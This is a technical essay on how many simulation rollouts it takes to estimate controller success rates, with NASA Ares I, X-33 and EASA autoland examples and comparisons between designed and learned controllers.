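Measuring p within one percentage point at 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) requires 18,445 rollouts. *A Statistical Theory for the Analysis of Uncertain Systems* (2007) uses the same formula, under the name Chernoff bound, and gives sample sizes from 738, for 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, to 3,800,452, for a tenth of a point at 99.9%. The number of rollouts is proportional to 1/ε², so each extra decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many.

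Hoeffding's bound is usually loose because it has to hold for every p. If the tester expected a success rate near 96.7%, the normal formula would require only about 1,240 rollouts to get within a percentage point. For the rocket's 100,000 rollouts, Hoeffding's margin is 0.43 percentage points, about four times the Wilson margin. It makes sense to use Hoeffding's bound before the campaign and a binomial interval afterwards. *MCPA* notes that the Clopper–Pearson margin is never wider than Hoeffding's for the same number of rollouts.

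Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, derived a much smaller number. Their bound applies to a measured performance, such as how far from the centre of the pad a rocket touches down, with larger values being worse. The tester runs N random conditions and notes the worst value, γ. If

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − η))

then, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction η of all conditions would give a result worse than γ. For η = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the answer is 299.

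Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, restate the result and show that it follows from one short calculation. If all possible conditions are ranked by how badly the controller does, the claim can be wrong only if none of the draws lands in the worst 1%. Each draw misses that 1% with probability 0.99, so all 299 miss with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The same algebra applies to a campaign with no failures.

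Hoeffding's 18,445 rollouts and Tempo's 299 serve different purposes. With Hoeffding's bound, the tester first sets a standard, such as landing within 16 units of the pad's centre, and then measures how often the controller meets it. The bound of Tempo and colleagues is for a tester who first sets the fraction of conditions allowed to be worse than the standard, and then takes the worst of the 299 landings as that standard. That landing might be 14 units from the centre or 400. In either case, probably at most 1% of conditions are worse, but the bound does not limit how much worse.

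Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket fails in about 3.3% of rollouts, so 299 rollouts would contain about ten failures. The worst result would almost certainly be a failed landing, and the bound would mean only that at most 1% of conditions produce something even worse. That doesn't tell us how often the rocket lands. The bound limits the failure probability to at most 1% only when the worst of the 299 results still meets the success criterion, in which case it is the same as the zero-failure limit.

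Engineers may want both kinds of answer for the same vehicle. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) describes software that provides both and applies it to an attitude-control benchmark based on the DEMETER satellite. One command estimates the worst value of the H∞ norm, the largest factor by which the control loop can amplify a disturbance at any frequency. Another estimates the probability that the norm stays below a chosen level.

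Neither formula contains the number of uncertain parameters, because each uses only one number from a rollout, a pass or fail for Hoeffding's bound and a performance value for Tempo's. By contrast, a grid covering every combination of just three values for each of the rocket's 11 uncertain quantities would take 177,147 rollouts, and a twelfth quantity would triple that.

Random sampling avoids this growth by leaving rare combinations of extreme values mostly untested. If 11 quantities vary independently, all of them fall in their worst tenth together once in a hundred billion rollouts on average. No practical campaign is likely to include that case. Both bounds still hold, because they concern only the fraction of conditions that are bad, and a dangerous combination can be a tiny fraction of all conditions.

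Testers who want success probabilities for several ranges of uncertainty can also save rollouts by reusing them. A draw from a wide uniform range that falls inside a narrower range also counts as a draw from the narrower one. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) uses this method to plot the probability of meeting a requirement against the size of the uncertainty, covering 100 sizes with 153,358 simulations. The points on such a curve are not independent, so one unlucky draw can affect many of them.

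All these sample sizes apply to one controller chosen before the test. Using the same draws to pick the best of several controllers raises the chance of error. According to Alamo and colleagues, it can rise by a factor of up to the number of candidates.

### Comparing two controllers on the same draws

When Nehma and colleagues moved their lander's target, its successes fell from 92 to 81 in 100. The two Wilson intervals overlap, since the first starts at 85.0% and the second ends at 87.5%. It is tempting to conclude that the results could be the same, but the right thing to look at is the difference. The standard error of a difference between two independent rates is

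√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

which here is 4.8 percentage points. The difference of 11 points therefore has a 95% interval of about 2 to 20 points. There probably is a real drop, but its size is very uncertain.

In simulation, a tester can compare two controllers more precisely by saving the random draws and giving both controllers the same masses, winds and sensor noise, a technique called *common random numbers*. If a storm is too strong for both controllers, both fail to land and the difference in their number of successful landings stays the same.

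Suppose controllers A and B each fly the same 2,000 conditions, with these invented results:

| | B lands | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A lands | 1,910 | 30 |
| A fails | 10 | 50 |

A succeeds in 97% of rollouts and B in 96%. If these had been separate campaigns, the margin on the 1-point difference would be 1.1 points either way, too wide to say which controller is better. With shared draws, the 1,960 conditions in which both landed or both failed favour neither controller. Writing b = 30 and c = 10 for the conditions that only one of them survived, the standard error is

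√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

and the margin shrinks to 0.6 points. A is better by somewhere between 0.4 and 1.6 points. Separate campaigns would need about 3.4 times as many rollouts for the same precision.

Running both controllers on the same random draws helps more when their outcomes are more strongly correlated. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that sharing draws across n runs lowers the variance of the difference in mean outcomes by 2/n times the covariance between the outcomes. If both controllers' outcomes have equal variance and correlation ρ, n paired runs give about the same precision as n/(1 − ρ) independent ones, which is ten times as many at ρ = 0.9. Pairing gives no gain at zero correlation and makes the comparison less precise when the correlation is negative.

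Sharma compared paired and independent analyses on an economic simulator, using learned government policies with and without a basic income. In one setting, the measured change in wealth inequality was −0.039 on the Gini scale. Analysing 44 runs as pairs gave an interval from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Correlations between paired results in that simulator were mostly above 0.9. Pairing would help less with two landing controllers that behave quite differently, since they might fail in different weather.

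The method can also help during training. *DC-Ada* (2026), which adapts the sensors of robot teams, tests each proposed change under the same random conditions as the current version. For a fixed number of rollouts, this reduces the chance of accepting an unhelpful change or rejecting a helpful one.

Two simulations that start from the same random seed can still get different draws. If the simulator takes turbulence and sensor noise from one stream of random numbers, a controller that triggers one extra draw shifts every later draw, and the two rockets fly through different turbulence from then on. To prevent this, the tester can generate all the turbulence before the flight or give each source of randomness its own stream.

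### Stopping when the result looks good

The ordinary confidence intervals assume that the tester chose the number of rollouts without regard to the results. Testers often break this assumption without meaning to, by running more rollouts after a disappointing result and stopping once the success rate improves.

A tester who wants to show that a controller fails in less than 1% of conditions could accept it after no failures in 299 rollouts, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. If the true failure probability is exactly 1%, any one of these plans, chosen in advance, has a slightly less than 5% chance of wrongly accepting the controller, which quality engineers call the consumer risk. But if the tester starts with 299 rollouts and extends to 473 and then 628 whenever there are too many failures to accept, that chance grows to 9.3%, because each extension is another opportunity to pass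 by luck. With no limit on the number of extensions, an ordinary 95% interval is certain to exclude the true value eventually.

In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in robotics, where people often compare two controllers on 10 to 60 physical trials each. They repeatedly applied Barnard's test, which compares two success rates after a fixed number of trials, as simulated results came in. When the controllers were equally good, the test declared a winner more often than the intended 5% of the time. Their own test, STEP, sets a maximum number of trials in advance and spreads the 5% chance of a false winner over every possible stopping point. In a towel-folding experiment, where the success rates after 50 trials were 56% and 92%, STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials of each controller.

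Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a more general sequential test called N-SCORE, which works like a bet. The tester starts with evidence X = 1. In each trial the old controller earns a score r₀ and the new one a score r₁, both between 0 and 1, and the tester updates the evidence:

X ← X · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

The method sets the stake ξ, a number between 0 and 1, using only earlier trials. As soon as X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate, the tester stops and declares the new controller better. If scores are 1 for success and 0 for failure and ξ stays at 0.5, X grows by 50% when only the new controller succeeds, falls by 50% when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same.

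If the new controller is no better, r₁ − r₀ averages zero or less, so X does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that X ever reaches 20 is then at most one in twenty. This limit holds throughout the test, so the tester may check X after each trial and stop at any time. Because the argument uses only the average difference, both controllers can share the same random draws. In the invented comparison above, with 30 conditions that only A survived and 10 that only B did, a constant stake of 0.5 would bring X to about 187, well past the threshold.

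Snyder and colleagues tested N-SCORE on recorded robot-arm trials, including five simulated tasks with 200 rollouts for each of two controllers, or 2,000 in total. With rollouts scored only as success or failure, N-SCORE would have needed 1,488 of them, compared with 1,280 for STEP, which is designed for that kind of data. With partial credit for completing part of a task, N-SCORE needed only 598. It distinguished the controllers in four tasks but used all the rollouts in the fifth without reaching a decision. The trials still have to be independent and come from a fixed test distribution.

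The same bet can test whether one controller's success probability exceeds a fixed requirement, such as 97%, if 0.97 replaces r₀. At the full stake of ξ = 1, each success multiplies X by 1.03, so X reaches 20 after 102 successes in a row. A fixed-length test would need 99, so being able to stop at any time takes three extra rollouts in this case. The full stake is risky because one failure multiplies X by 0.03, which wipes out nearly all the evidence. A smaller stake loses less after a failure but needs more successes to reach 20. When simulation takes little compute, fixing a large number of rollouts in advance is simpler and works just as well.

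## How does aerospace use random simulation for conventional controllers?

Aerospace engineers usually fix the number of rollouts in advance, because a vehicle's written requirements include the pass mark. They call this use of random simulation *dispersion analysis*, because it shows how far the vehicle's behaviour spreads around the planned flight. Ares I, the two-stage rocket that NASA was designing in the late 2000s to carry astronauts, is a well-documented case. It used a conventional PID controller for pitch and yaw, so its engineers knew what each gain was for before they ran any rollouts. They used the rollouts to check that the vehicle would meet its requirements and to decide how strong its parts had to be.

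### Consumer risk and producer risk

According to Hanson and Beard, a NASA requirement specifies what the vehicle must do, such as deliver a certain mass to a certain orbit, and how engineers must verify it. Typically, they must use Monte Carlo simulation to show that the vehicle succeeds in a stated share of cases, with no more than 10% consumer risk. A common share is 99.865%, the part of a bell curve below three standard deviations above the mean.

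The 10% chance of wrongly accepting a design applies to one right at the limit, and a much worse design has a smaller chance of passing. The share of accepted designs that are bad also depends on how many bad designs are tested, so it need not be 10%.

Hanson and Beard work through an example with 5 failures in 2,000 samples, an observed failure rate of 0.25%. This result is not enough to show that the design meets a 0.25% limit, because a design with a true failure probability of 0.28% would produce five or fewer failures in about half of all such campaigns. By the binomial formula, that chance falls to 10% when the true probability reaches 0.463%. The engineers can therefore claim with 90% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.463%, nearly twice the observed rate.

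To verify a failure limit of 0.135%, engineers can choose among several acceptance plans, each with a set number of rollouts and allowed failures. All the plans below have a consumer risk of 10%. The last column shows how a good design, one that fails on 0.05% of flights (1 in 2,000), would fare under each plan, calculated with the binomial formula.

| Rollouts | Failures allowed | Allowed failure rate | Chance of rejecting the good design |
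|---|---|---|---|
| 1,705 | 0 | 0% | 57% |
| 2,880 | 1 | 0.035% | 42% |
| 3,941 | 2 | 0.051% | 32% |
| 11,410 | 10 | 0.088% | 3% |

The chance of rejecting a good design is the *producer risk*. Under the plan with the fewest rollouts, more than half of all campaigns would reject a design that is nearly three times better than the requirement, and the engineers might then add weight or redesign something that worked. Adding rollouts keeps the consumer risk at 10% and mainly reduces the producer risk.

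A test plan can also limit both risks. If the consumer's limit on failure probability is 0.25% and the producer wants designs at 0.125% to pass, allowing 13 failures in 7,579 rollouts keeps each risk at 10%. Reliably passing designs closer to the limit takes far more rollouts. Against a limit of 0.27%, a plan that allows 2 failures in 2,000 rollouts rejects a design with a 0.20% failure probability about 75% of the time. Allowing 44 failures in 20,000 lowers that to about 25%.

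### Order statistics

Early in a design, there may be no pass/fail requirement to test against. Structural engineers instead need the campaign to estimate the peak load they should build for. They could ask for the load that 99.865% of flights stay below, again with 10% consumer risk.

Hanson and Beard bound the 99.865th percentile of peak load using *order statistics*, the values in a campaign sorted by size. With 90% confidence, the largest of 1,705 simulated peak loads is at least as high as the true percentile. As with Tempo and colleagues' 299 rollouts, this follows from the chance that every run misses the worst conditions. The chance that all 1,705 miss the worst 0.135% is 0.99865¹⁷⁰⁵, or 10%. The acceptance plans also apply here, so the second-largest of 2,880 loads or the third-largest of 3,941 would also work. The method applies whatever the shape of the load's distribution.

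The Ares I campaigns had 2,000 rollouts each, which falls between the first two plans. Hanson and Beard interpolate between the two largest values:

x = x₁₉₉₉ + 0.749 · (x₂₀₀₀ − x₁₉₉₉)

The weight is (2,880 − 2,000)/(2,880 − 1,705), or about 0.75, which is the distance from 2,000 to the larger plan as a fraction of the gap between the two plans. If the two highest loads were 100 and 104 units, the design load would be 103. A spreadsheet's percentile function would return a number between the third- and fourth-largest values, which is more likely than not to be too low.

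Order statistics waste most of the data, since the estimate depends on one or two rollouts out of thousands. They also tend to overshoot the required percentile. For example, the largest of 1,705 loads has a 10% chance of lying beyond the 99.994th percentile. The engineers would then build for a load exceeded about once in 16,000 flights, when the requirement was only once in 740.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

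Showing with 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a million takes about 2.3 million rollouts without a failure. When all the results fall well inside the limit, Hanson and Beard suggest instead fitting a probability distribution to them and finding the value at which the probability of a more extreme result is one in a million. For results that do not follow a bell curve, they suggest fitting only the tail, for instance the outermost 10%, or 200 values in a campaign of 2,000 rollouts.

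Fitting a curve uses more of the data than order statistics do, but the choice of curve is hard to check against the data. For example, the logistic distribution looks much like a bell curve. With the same standard deviation, the highest 2.5% of values start at 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for the bell curve and 2.02 for the logistic. The highest millionth of values start at 4.75 for the bell curve and 7.6 for the logistic. Statistical tests for a bell curve can't confirm the choice, because they sometimes accept data that came from a different distribution.

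Hanson and Hall's plot of simulated stage separations gives a collision probability of about one in six million. A few thousand simulation runs are too few to estimate a probability that small by counting collisions, so the figure presumably comes from a fitted curve. It seems safer to take it as a sign that collision is very unlikely if the tail of the distribution has the assumed shape than as a measured rate.

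### Heavy and slow, light and fast

Counting and curve fitting both treat a campaign's random draws as one pool. Hanson and Beard argue that engineers should first sort the uncertainties by when they will learn the true values, because that determines how they can respond. Technicians weigh the parts and test-fire the engine before launch, so the programme can still redesign the trajectory or reduce the payload if the vehicle is sluggish. Launch staff measure the wind on the day and can wait for better weather. The controller has to cope with whatever remains unknown at liftoff.

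The uncertainty about a particular vehicle is largely epistemic, since the rocket on the pad has one dry mass and one engine. NASA's engineers built a few fixed *vehicle models* at the extremes of what the factory might deliver and ran a separate campaign for each, rather than drawing new vehicle properties for every rollout. The heavy/slow model had the worst payload performance and left the launch pad most slowly. The light/fast model had the highest air loads and heating. A hybrid with a slow first stage and a fast upper stage had the highest acceleration late in the flight.

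Hanson and Hall give enough numbers to reconstruct the heavy/slow model. For each quantity, they calculated how much payload the rocket would gain or lose if that quantity moved by one standard deviation. The first stage's burn rate was worth 317 lb, the upper-stage engine's thrust 273 lb, its fuel efficiency 228 lb and drag 153 lb, while four component masses accounted for 97, 78, 28 and 3 lb. If the eight vary independently, their combined standard deviation is

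√(317² + 273² + 228² + 153² + 97² + 78² + 28² + 3²) = 516 lb

To cover 99.73% of vehicles, the engineers chose a rocket whose lift capacity was 2.782 standard deviations, or 1,437 lb, below the expected value. Many combinations of burn rate, thrust and mass would produce that loss, so they picked the most probable one. If all eight quantities were normally distributed, the burn rate in that combination would be about 1.7 standard deviations low, while the mass of the section between the stages would barely change because it affects lift capacity by only 3 lb.

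An older approach sets every quantity to its unfavorable extreme at once. With the same eight quantities, each 2.782 standard deviations off, the loss would be 3,274 lb, more than twice as much, but a rocket with all eight errors that large would almost never be built. Jackson and Straube, in *Orion Flight Performance Design Trades*, note that this approach adds little conservatism when one or two quantities dominate. If one quantity caused a loss of 300 lb and another 50 lb, adding them would give 350 lb, and combining them statistically would give 304 lb. In such cases, they say, the simple worst-case calculation is often the most robust choice.

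A single pooled campaign can hide a bad vehicle. Suppose one assembled rocket in a hundred is so heavy and slow that it fails on 10% of its flights, while the others fail on 0.03%. The pooled failure probability is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.03%, or about 0.13%, which meets the 0.135% limit. But the crew of the slow rocket would face a 10% chance of failure, even though the programme could have identified that rocket by weighing it and testing its engines.

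Averaging over time can do the same. Jackson and Straube worked on Orion, the capsule that the Ares I rocket was to carry. Orion had a small rocket tower to pull it away from a failing booster. The tower had to succeed in 95% of aborts, averaged over the ascent. But in simulations without added ballast, more than 35% of aborts at the worst altitude, a little above 30,000 ft, ended with the capsule tumbling out of control. The team therefore also aimed to limit the failure rate at each point of the ascent, and studied how much weight in the nose this would require.

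NASA only partly separated the two kinds of uncertainty. The pitching-moment coefficient, the rocket's vibration modes and the sloshing of its propellant all have nearly fixed true values, but the engineers redrew them in every rollout. Separate vehicle models for each quantity would have multiplied the number of campaigns, and the effects on the controller are too nonlinear to be added together as payload losses can be. Hanson and Beard advise also testing these quantities one at a time, so that the design still works if a sensitive one has an unfavorable value. Without these individual tests, the pooled campaign has the same weakness that the vehicle models are meant to remove.

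### What the Ares I campaigns found

Hanson and Hall report eight campaigns of 2,000 rollouts, each campaign with its own combination of vehicle model, mission, month and launch time. No single combination gave the worst result on every measure. The light/fast vehicle model reached its highest dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air, in summer. The bending load on the structure depends on both dynamic pressure and how far the nose points away from the airflow, and it peaked in February because of the winter winds. Simulations that assumed perfect pointing underestimated this load, because a steering error of just a degree or two at high speed adds a lot to it.

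The campaigns also exposed faults in the controller. In most rollouts the upper stage pointed within 1.5° of its commanded yaw angle when the engine shut down, but in a few the error was much larger. With a PID controller, the engineers could trace those rollouts in a few steps to the integral gain, which corrects persistent errors and was far too low for certain combinations of disturbances. They raised it, repeated the stability analysis and ran the campaign again, and the large errors disappeared. They also reduced a pitch error about 80 seconds into the flight by adjusting the proportional gain.

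A rollout beyond a limit sometimes represented a delayed launch rather than a lost rocket. For wind loads, the engineers assumed a structural limit of 6,400 units. They set aside 600 for changes in the wind after the last balloon measurement and 400 as margin, so they allowed a launch only if the measured wind implied a load below 5,400. Under that rule, the light/fast rocket on a lunar mission in February could launch in 99.6% of cases, and the crew would wait in the other 0.4%.

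For rare equipment faults, they ran campaigns in which the fault always occurred. One campaign simulated the failure of one of the motors that push the spent first stage away, and another simulated steering actuators freezing in place. In the second, the crew generally had at least two seconds to escape between the first abort signal and structural failure. Such campaigns give plenty of data on surviving a fault but don't measure how often it occurs.

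### The X-33

Engineers can learn a lot from the individual rollouts behind a success rate, as a campaign for a different NASA vehicle shows. The X-33 was an uncrewed prototype spaceplane designed to take off vertically in California and land itself on a runway in Utah. In *A Monte Carlo Dispersion Analysis of the X-33 Simulation Software*, Williams (2001) simulated 1,000 flights, each of which took about 15 minutes to compute. She varied 26 aerodynamic coefficients, the lift-to-drag ratio, the mass and its distribution, engine performance, propellant loads and navigation errors. The simulations had no wind, and she switched off the variations in the small control thrusters.

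A successful landing meant no loss of control, a descent rate below 6 ft per second and an airspeed between 160 and 190 knots. The vehicle missed the speed range in 46 of the 1,000 rollouts (4.6%). The simulated air was still, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the X-33 would have landed safely in Utah.

Some of the most useful findings came from runs that counted as successes. The vehicle nearly always touched down 20 to 30 ft left of the runway's centre line, because the guidance software and the simulated world used slightly different runway coordinates. The engineers already knew of this error, but the success rate alone would not have revealed it, since the success criterion did not include sideways position.

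Run 492 was worse. The simulation recorded a landing after 820 seconds, but at about 450 seconds the aerodynamic load had far exceeded the design limit, and the real vehicle would probably have broken up. The simulator had no rule to end the flight for excessive load, so the success criterion did not catch the problem. In the same run, the centre of gravity was unusually far back, at 3.3 standard deviations from its expected position. Williams notes that the simulation applied this variation twice, once in the mass model and once in the propellant model, which made the test distribution wrong.

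NASA withdrew the X-33's funding before it flew, so nobody could compare these results with a real landing.

### Automatic landing

Airliners that land themselves have to meet a numerical risk limit. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's certification rules, lists acceptable probabilities for several kinds of bad touchdown:

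| Event | All conditions vary as expected | One condition held at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the runway threshold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in 1,000,000 (beyond 823 m) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centre line | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load above the structural limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
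| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The manufacturer has to consider aircraft weight, centre of gravity, flap settings, wind, turbulence, the radio guidance beam and equipment tolerances. The right-hand column addresses the problem that led NASA to separate vehicle models. An aircraft that lands well on average but badly at its maximum weight could pass the first test and fail the second. For wind, EASA scales the allowed risk according to how often the given wind occurs.

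Flight tests cannot demonstrate probabilities this small. Manufacturers have typically flown about 100 landings, and by the rule of three, 100 landings without a problem show only that the failure probability is below about 3%, which is 30,000 times the usual limit. EASA uses the landings to validate the simulation from which the probability is calculated. The flights should reach the full steady wind for which the manufacturer wants approval. If winds that strong do not occur during testing, EASA may accept at least four landings at 80% or more of that wind, provided that the simulation matches them and the landing system still has margin.

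EASA also limits how far a manufacturer may use simulation to extend an approval to higher airports, where the air is thinner. With flight tests at 5,000 ft, simulation can extend the approval to 8,000 ft. With tests at 9,000 ft, it can extend the approval only to 10,000 ft, and from 11,000 ft upwards it cannot extend it. These limits are an unusually concrete rule for how far to trust a simulator outside the conditions in which it has been checked.

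### The evidence around a campaign

On Ares I, control design started with stability analysis. Engineers approximated the rocket by linear equations and calculated its *stability margins*, meaning how much stronger or later the controller's reactions could become before the rocket started to oscillate out of control. They then tested the design in single detailed simulations, and after that in Monte Carlo campaigns. Hanson and Hall write that many problems were found before the random runs began. A stability margin also covers errors that nobody thought to include in the test distribution, as long as they have the same effect as stronger or later reactions.

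*Linear covariance analysis* estimates the spread of trajectories without any random draws. Engineers approximate the vehicle and controller by linear equations around the planned flight and carry a matrix of variances and covariances, P, forward one time step at a time:

P(k+1) = A · P(k) · Aᵀ + Q

Here A describes how a small deviation at one step affects the deviation at the next, including the controller's reaction, and Q accounts for the new disturbances. Suppose 90% of a position error remains after each step, and disturbances add a new error with a standard deviation of 1 m. The variance then follows P(k+1) = 0.81 · P(k) + 1 and settles at 5.26, so the position error has a standard deviation of about 2.3 m.

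One such pass can replace thousands of rollouts, which makes it practical to compare many sensors or engines early in a design. Because the variances from independent sources add up, engineers can also see which source contributes most. The approximation works only for small deviations, so it cannot represent an actuator that reaches its stop or a capsule that starts to tumble, and these cases often determine whether a flight fails. Engineers therefore check it against Monte Carlo results before relying on it.

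Engineers use component tests to set the ranges of the random draws. The uncertainty in the X-33's centre of gravity came from the tolerance of the scales used to weigh it. Its aerodynamic uncertainties came from comparing predictions for earlier aircraft of similar shape with their flight data. A campaign with ranges like these bases its test distribution on measurements, although the simulator can still be wrong in other ways. Jackson and Straube tell analysts to work out the physics first and to find the reason for any surprising simulation result.

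Flight data can show whether a simulation is accurate. NASA flew Ares I-X, a test version of the Ares I rocket, in October 2009. In *Ares I-X Separation and Reentry Trajectory Analyses*, Tartabini and Starr compare the flight with 5,000 rollouts simulated before the launch. The two stages collided after separating in 8 of the rollouts, which the project considered an acceptable risk. They did not collide in the real flight, and both came down well inside the predicted areas of ocean.

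The falling first stage was a harder test. In simulation, it met peak air pressure broadside in 58.6% of runs, tail-first in 37.3% and nose-first in 4.1%. The real stage came down tail-first. Its peak pressure was 1,065 lb per square foot, within the predicted range of 292 to 4,420, but that range would have included almost any outcome, so the agreement is weak evidence for the simulator. The stage's tumble rate is more informative. It dipped between 5 and 15 seconds after separation, and the simulation reproduced the dip only when it included the disturbed air behind the upper stage.

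The engineers had also left out slag, the residue that collects in the rear of a solid rocket motor, because a stage without it is more likely to fall nose-first, the outcome they feared most. This was cautious about nose-first falls but distorted the probabilities of the other outcomes. When they added 2,000 lb of slag and the measured flight conditions, a tail-first fall became the most likely outcome, at 53.5%.

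NASA still makes such comparisons. For Artemis I, the first flight of its Space Launch System rocket, a separate NASA group built its own simulations to check the programme's. Fleck, VanZwieten Cook and colleagues (2025) report in *Independent Verification and Validation for Artemis I Ascent Integrated Flight Performance Simulation* that the simulations generally agreed closely with each other and with the flight. Where the simulations disagreed, the engineers used the differences to look for ways to improve the models for later missions.

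## What changes when the controller is learned?

NASA's engineers had already calculated the controller's stability margins before they ran their 2,000-rollout campaigns for Ares I. A neural network usually has no such margins, so the case for trusting it depends more on its test campaign. The confidence interval is calculated the same way for both kinds of controller. If a PID controller and a network each succeed in 980 of 1,000 rollouts, each has a 95% Wilson interval of 96.9% to 98.7%. The two cases differ in what else the engineers know about the controller and how they arrived at it.

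### One success rate, two controllers

| | Designed controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | A few gains, each with a known purpose | Usually thousands of weights, with no known purpose for any single one |
| Evidence before the campaign | Stability margins and single detailed simulations | Reward earned in training |
| Earlier use of rollouts | Checking, and sometimes retuning a gain | Setting every parameter |
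| Response to a failed rollout | Find the cause and change a gain | Usually retrain, which produces a new controller |
| Conditions outside the test ranges | Margins cover some of them | Only further tests cover them |

The last row has the biggest effect on what engineers can conclude from a success rate. Suppose a PID controller's stability margins allow its reactions to become twice as strong. If the real vehicle's steering is 20% more powerful than in any rollout, the reactions become 20% stronger, which is well inside the margin. The engineers can expect the vehicle to stay stable near its planned flight path, even though they never simulated that case. A network might also keep the vehicle stable, but a 98% success rate in the rollouts is no evidence that it would.

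Testers can measure something like a margin for a network by delaying or strengthening its commands in simulation until it starts to fail. Chowdhury and Joshi do part of this by breaking down their results by command delay, but they stop at two frames, which doesn't show how much delay would make landing impossible.

### Familiar conditions

Training and testing often use the same sampler, the code that draws the random conditions. Chowdhury and Joshi's network, for example, was trained and tested with the same ranges of thrust, drag and command delay. The test draws were new, so the network could not have memorised them, and the success rate is a fair estimate of the success probability under that distribution. But it measures performance only under the kind of conditions the network was trained for.

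Engineers working on conventional controllers do this too, as when the Ares I team retuned a gain and repeated the campaign. But they adjusted only a few gains, while training adjusts thousands of weights over millions of decisions, which leaves much more room to fit the controller to one test distribution. A PID controller's formula stays the same outside the tested range, so a larger error produces a larger correction until the actuators reach their limits. Training does little to constrain how a network responds to measurements unlike any in its training data.

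*Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* shows how abruptly performance can drop at the edge of that data. The researchers trained small guidance networks of about 2,500 parameters each in two ways. In behavioural cloning, a program computes hundreds of thousands of optimal trajectories around one planned flight, and the network learns to copy their thrust commands. Reinforcement learning uses no such examples.

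Each network controlled the spacecraft in 200 simulated missions for each of four kinds of error. A mission succeeded if the spacecraft arrived within set limits of distance and speed relative to the target.

| Mission | Training method | Errors in starting state | Missed thrust | Navigation errors | Thrust errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous on a circular orbit | Cloning | 100% | 98.5% | 98% | 84.5% |
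| | Reinforcement | 100% | 93% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Earth to Mars | Cloning | 4% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| | Reinforcement | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 87% |
| Landing on asteroid Psyche | Cloning | 22% | 64.5% | 82% | 0% |
| | Reinforcement | 100% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Landing on comet 67P | Cloning | 100% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| | Reinforcement | 100% | 96% | 74.5% | 100% |

At comet 67P, navigation errors pushed the spacecraft far outside the trajectories that the cloned network had learned from, and all 200 missions failed. The same network succeeded in every mission when the errors were in the starting state or thrust, so testing only those two kinds of error would have missed the problem. Reinforcement learning did better in most campaigns, probably because random starting states and actions during training exposed it to a wider range of situations.

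Unfamiliar conditions don't explain all the low figures. On the flight to Mars, even with no errors, the cloned network arrived at 1,502 m/s relative to the planet, above the limit of 1,000 m/s. In the comet landing without errors, it reached the surface 102 m from its target, far outside the stated limit of 5 m, yet its success rate with errors in the starting state is 100%. The random tests probably used a looser limit.

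Two hundred missions are enough to distinguish a 0% success rate from 100%, so the largest gaps in the table are not due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain. In the circular-orbit rendezvous with navigation errors, the cloned network failed four times and the other network never did. If the two were equally reliable, all four failures would still occur in the same network one time in eight. With missed thrust, the cloned network failed 3 times and the other 14 times, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. Even 200 successes in a row are consistent with a failure probability of up to 1.5%. Each campaign contains only one kind of error, so the results do not show how any of these networks would perform with several at once.

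### Beyond the training ranges

Testers can also test outside the training range by freezing the network and increasing one uncertainty step by step until the controller fails a requirement. In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026) did this for a flight from Earth to Mars.

Their controller is part conventional and part learned. A standard optimiser first plans the trajectory and a series of engine impulses. Before each impulse, a network computes a correction, Δv_corr, and a matrix of feedback gains, K. The spacecraft then fires

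Δv = Δv_plan + Δv_corr + K · (x − x̄)

where x is its actual position and velocity and x̄ is the reference state at that moment. During training, 512 simulated spacecraft fly together with different starting errors. The reward penalises the 95th percentile of their fuel use and of their distance from Mars, instead of the average. With 512 spacecraft, that percentile is the 487th value in order of size, so only 25 spacecraft lie beyond it and the estimate is fairly noisy.

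Chaudhary and colleagues therefore recalculated their final results from 100,000 new rollouts. Every spacecraft arrived within 577,000 km of Mars, where the planet's gravity dominates, and the worst miss was about 397,000 km. By the rule of three, the failure probability is below 0.003%, compared with a permitted maximum of 5%. This is a strong result for the simulator, but the simulation always gave the controller the spacecraft's exact position and velocity, so more rollouts would not show the effect of navigation errors.

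They also trained a second network on starting errors drawn from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve, with the same mean and standard deviation. It too succeeded in all 100,000 rollouts, but its 95th-percentile fuel use was higher, at 13.08 km/s of velocity change against 12.66. "Distribution-agnostic" describes the design method, which works with any distribution that a computer can sample. They tested each network only with the distribution it was trained on, so the two campaigns don't show how either network would do with the other's. The difference could matter because the uniform errors never exceed 1.73 standard deviations, while about one bell-curve draw in twelve does.

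The test outside the training range concerned random disturbances during the flight. Training included none. The researchers then added them at the level they expected, and at multiples of it:

| Disturbance level | 95th percentile of distance from Mars | Reached Mars | All requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 221,000 km | 100% | Yes |
| Expected | 220,000 km | 100% | Yes |
| 15 times | 255,000 km | 100% | Yes |
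| 29.7 times | 357,000 km | 100% | No |
| 48.9 times | 578,000 km | 94.9% | No |
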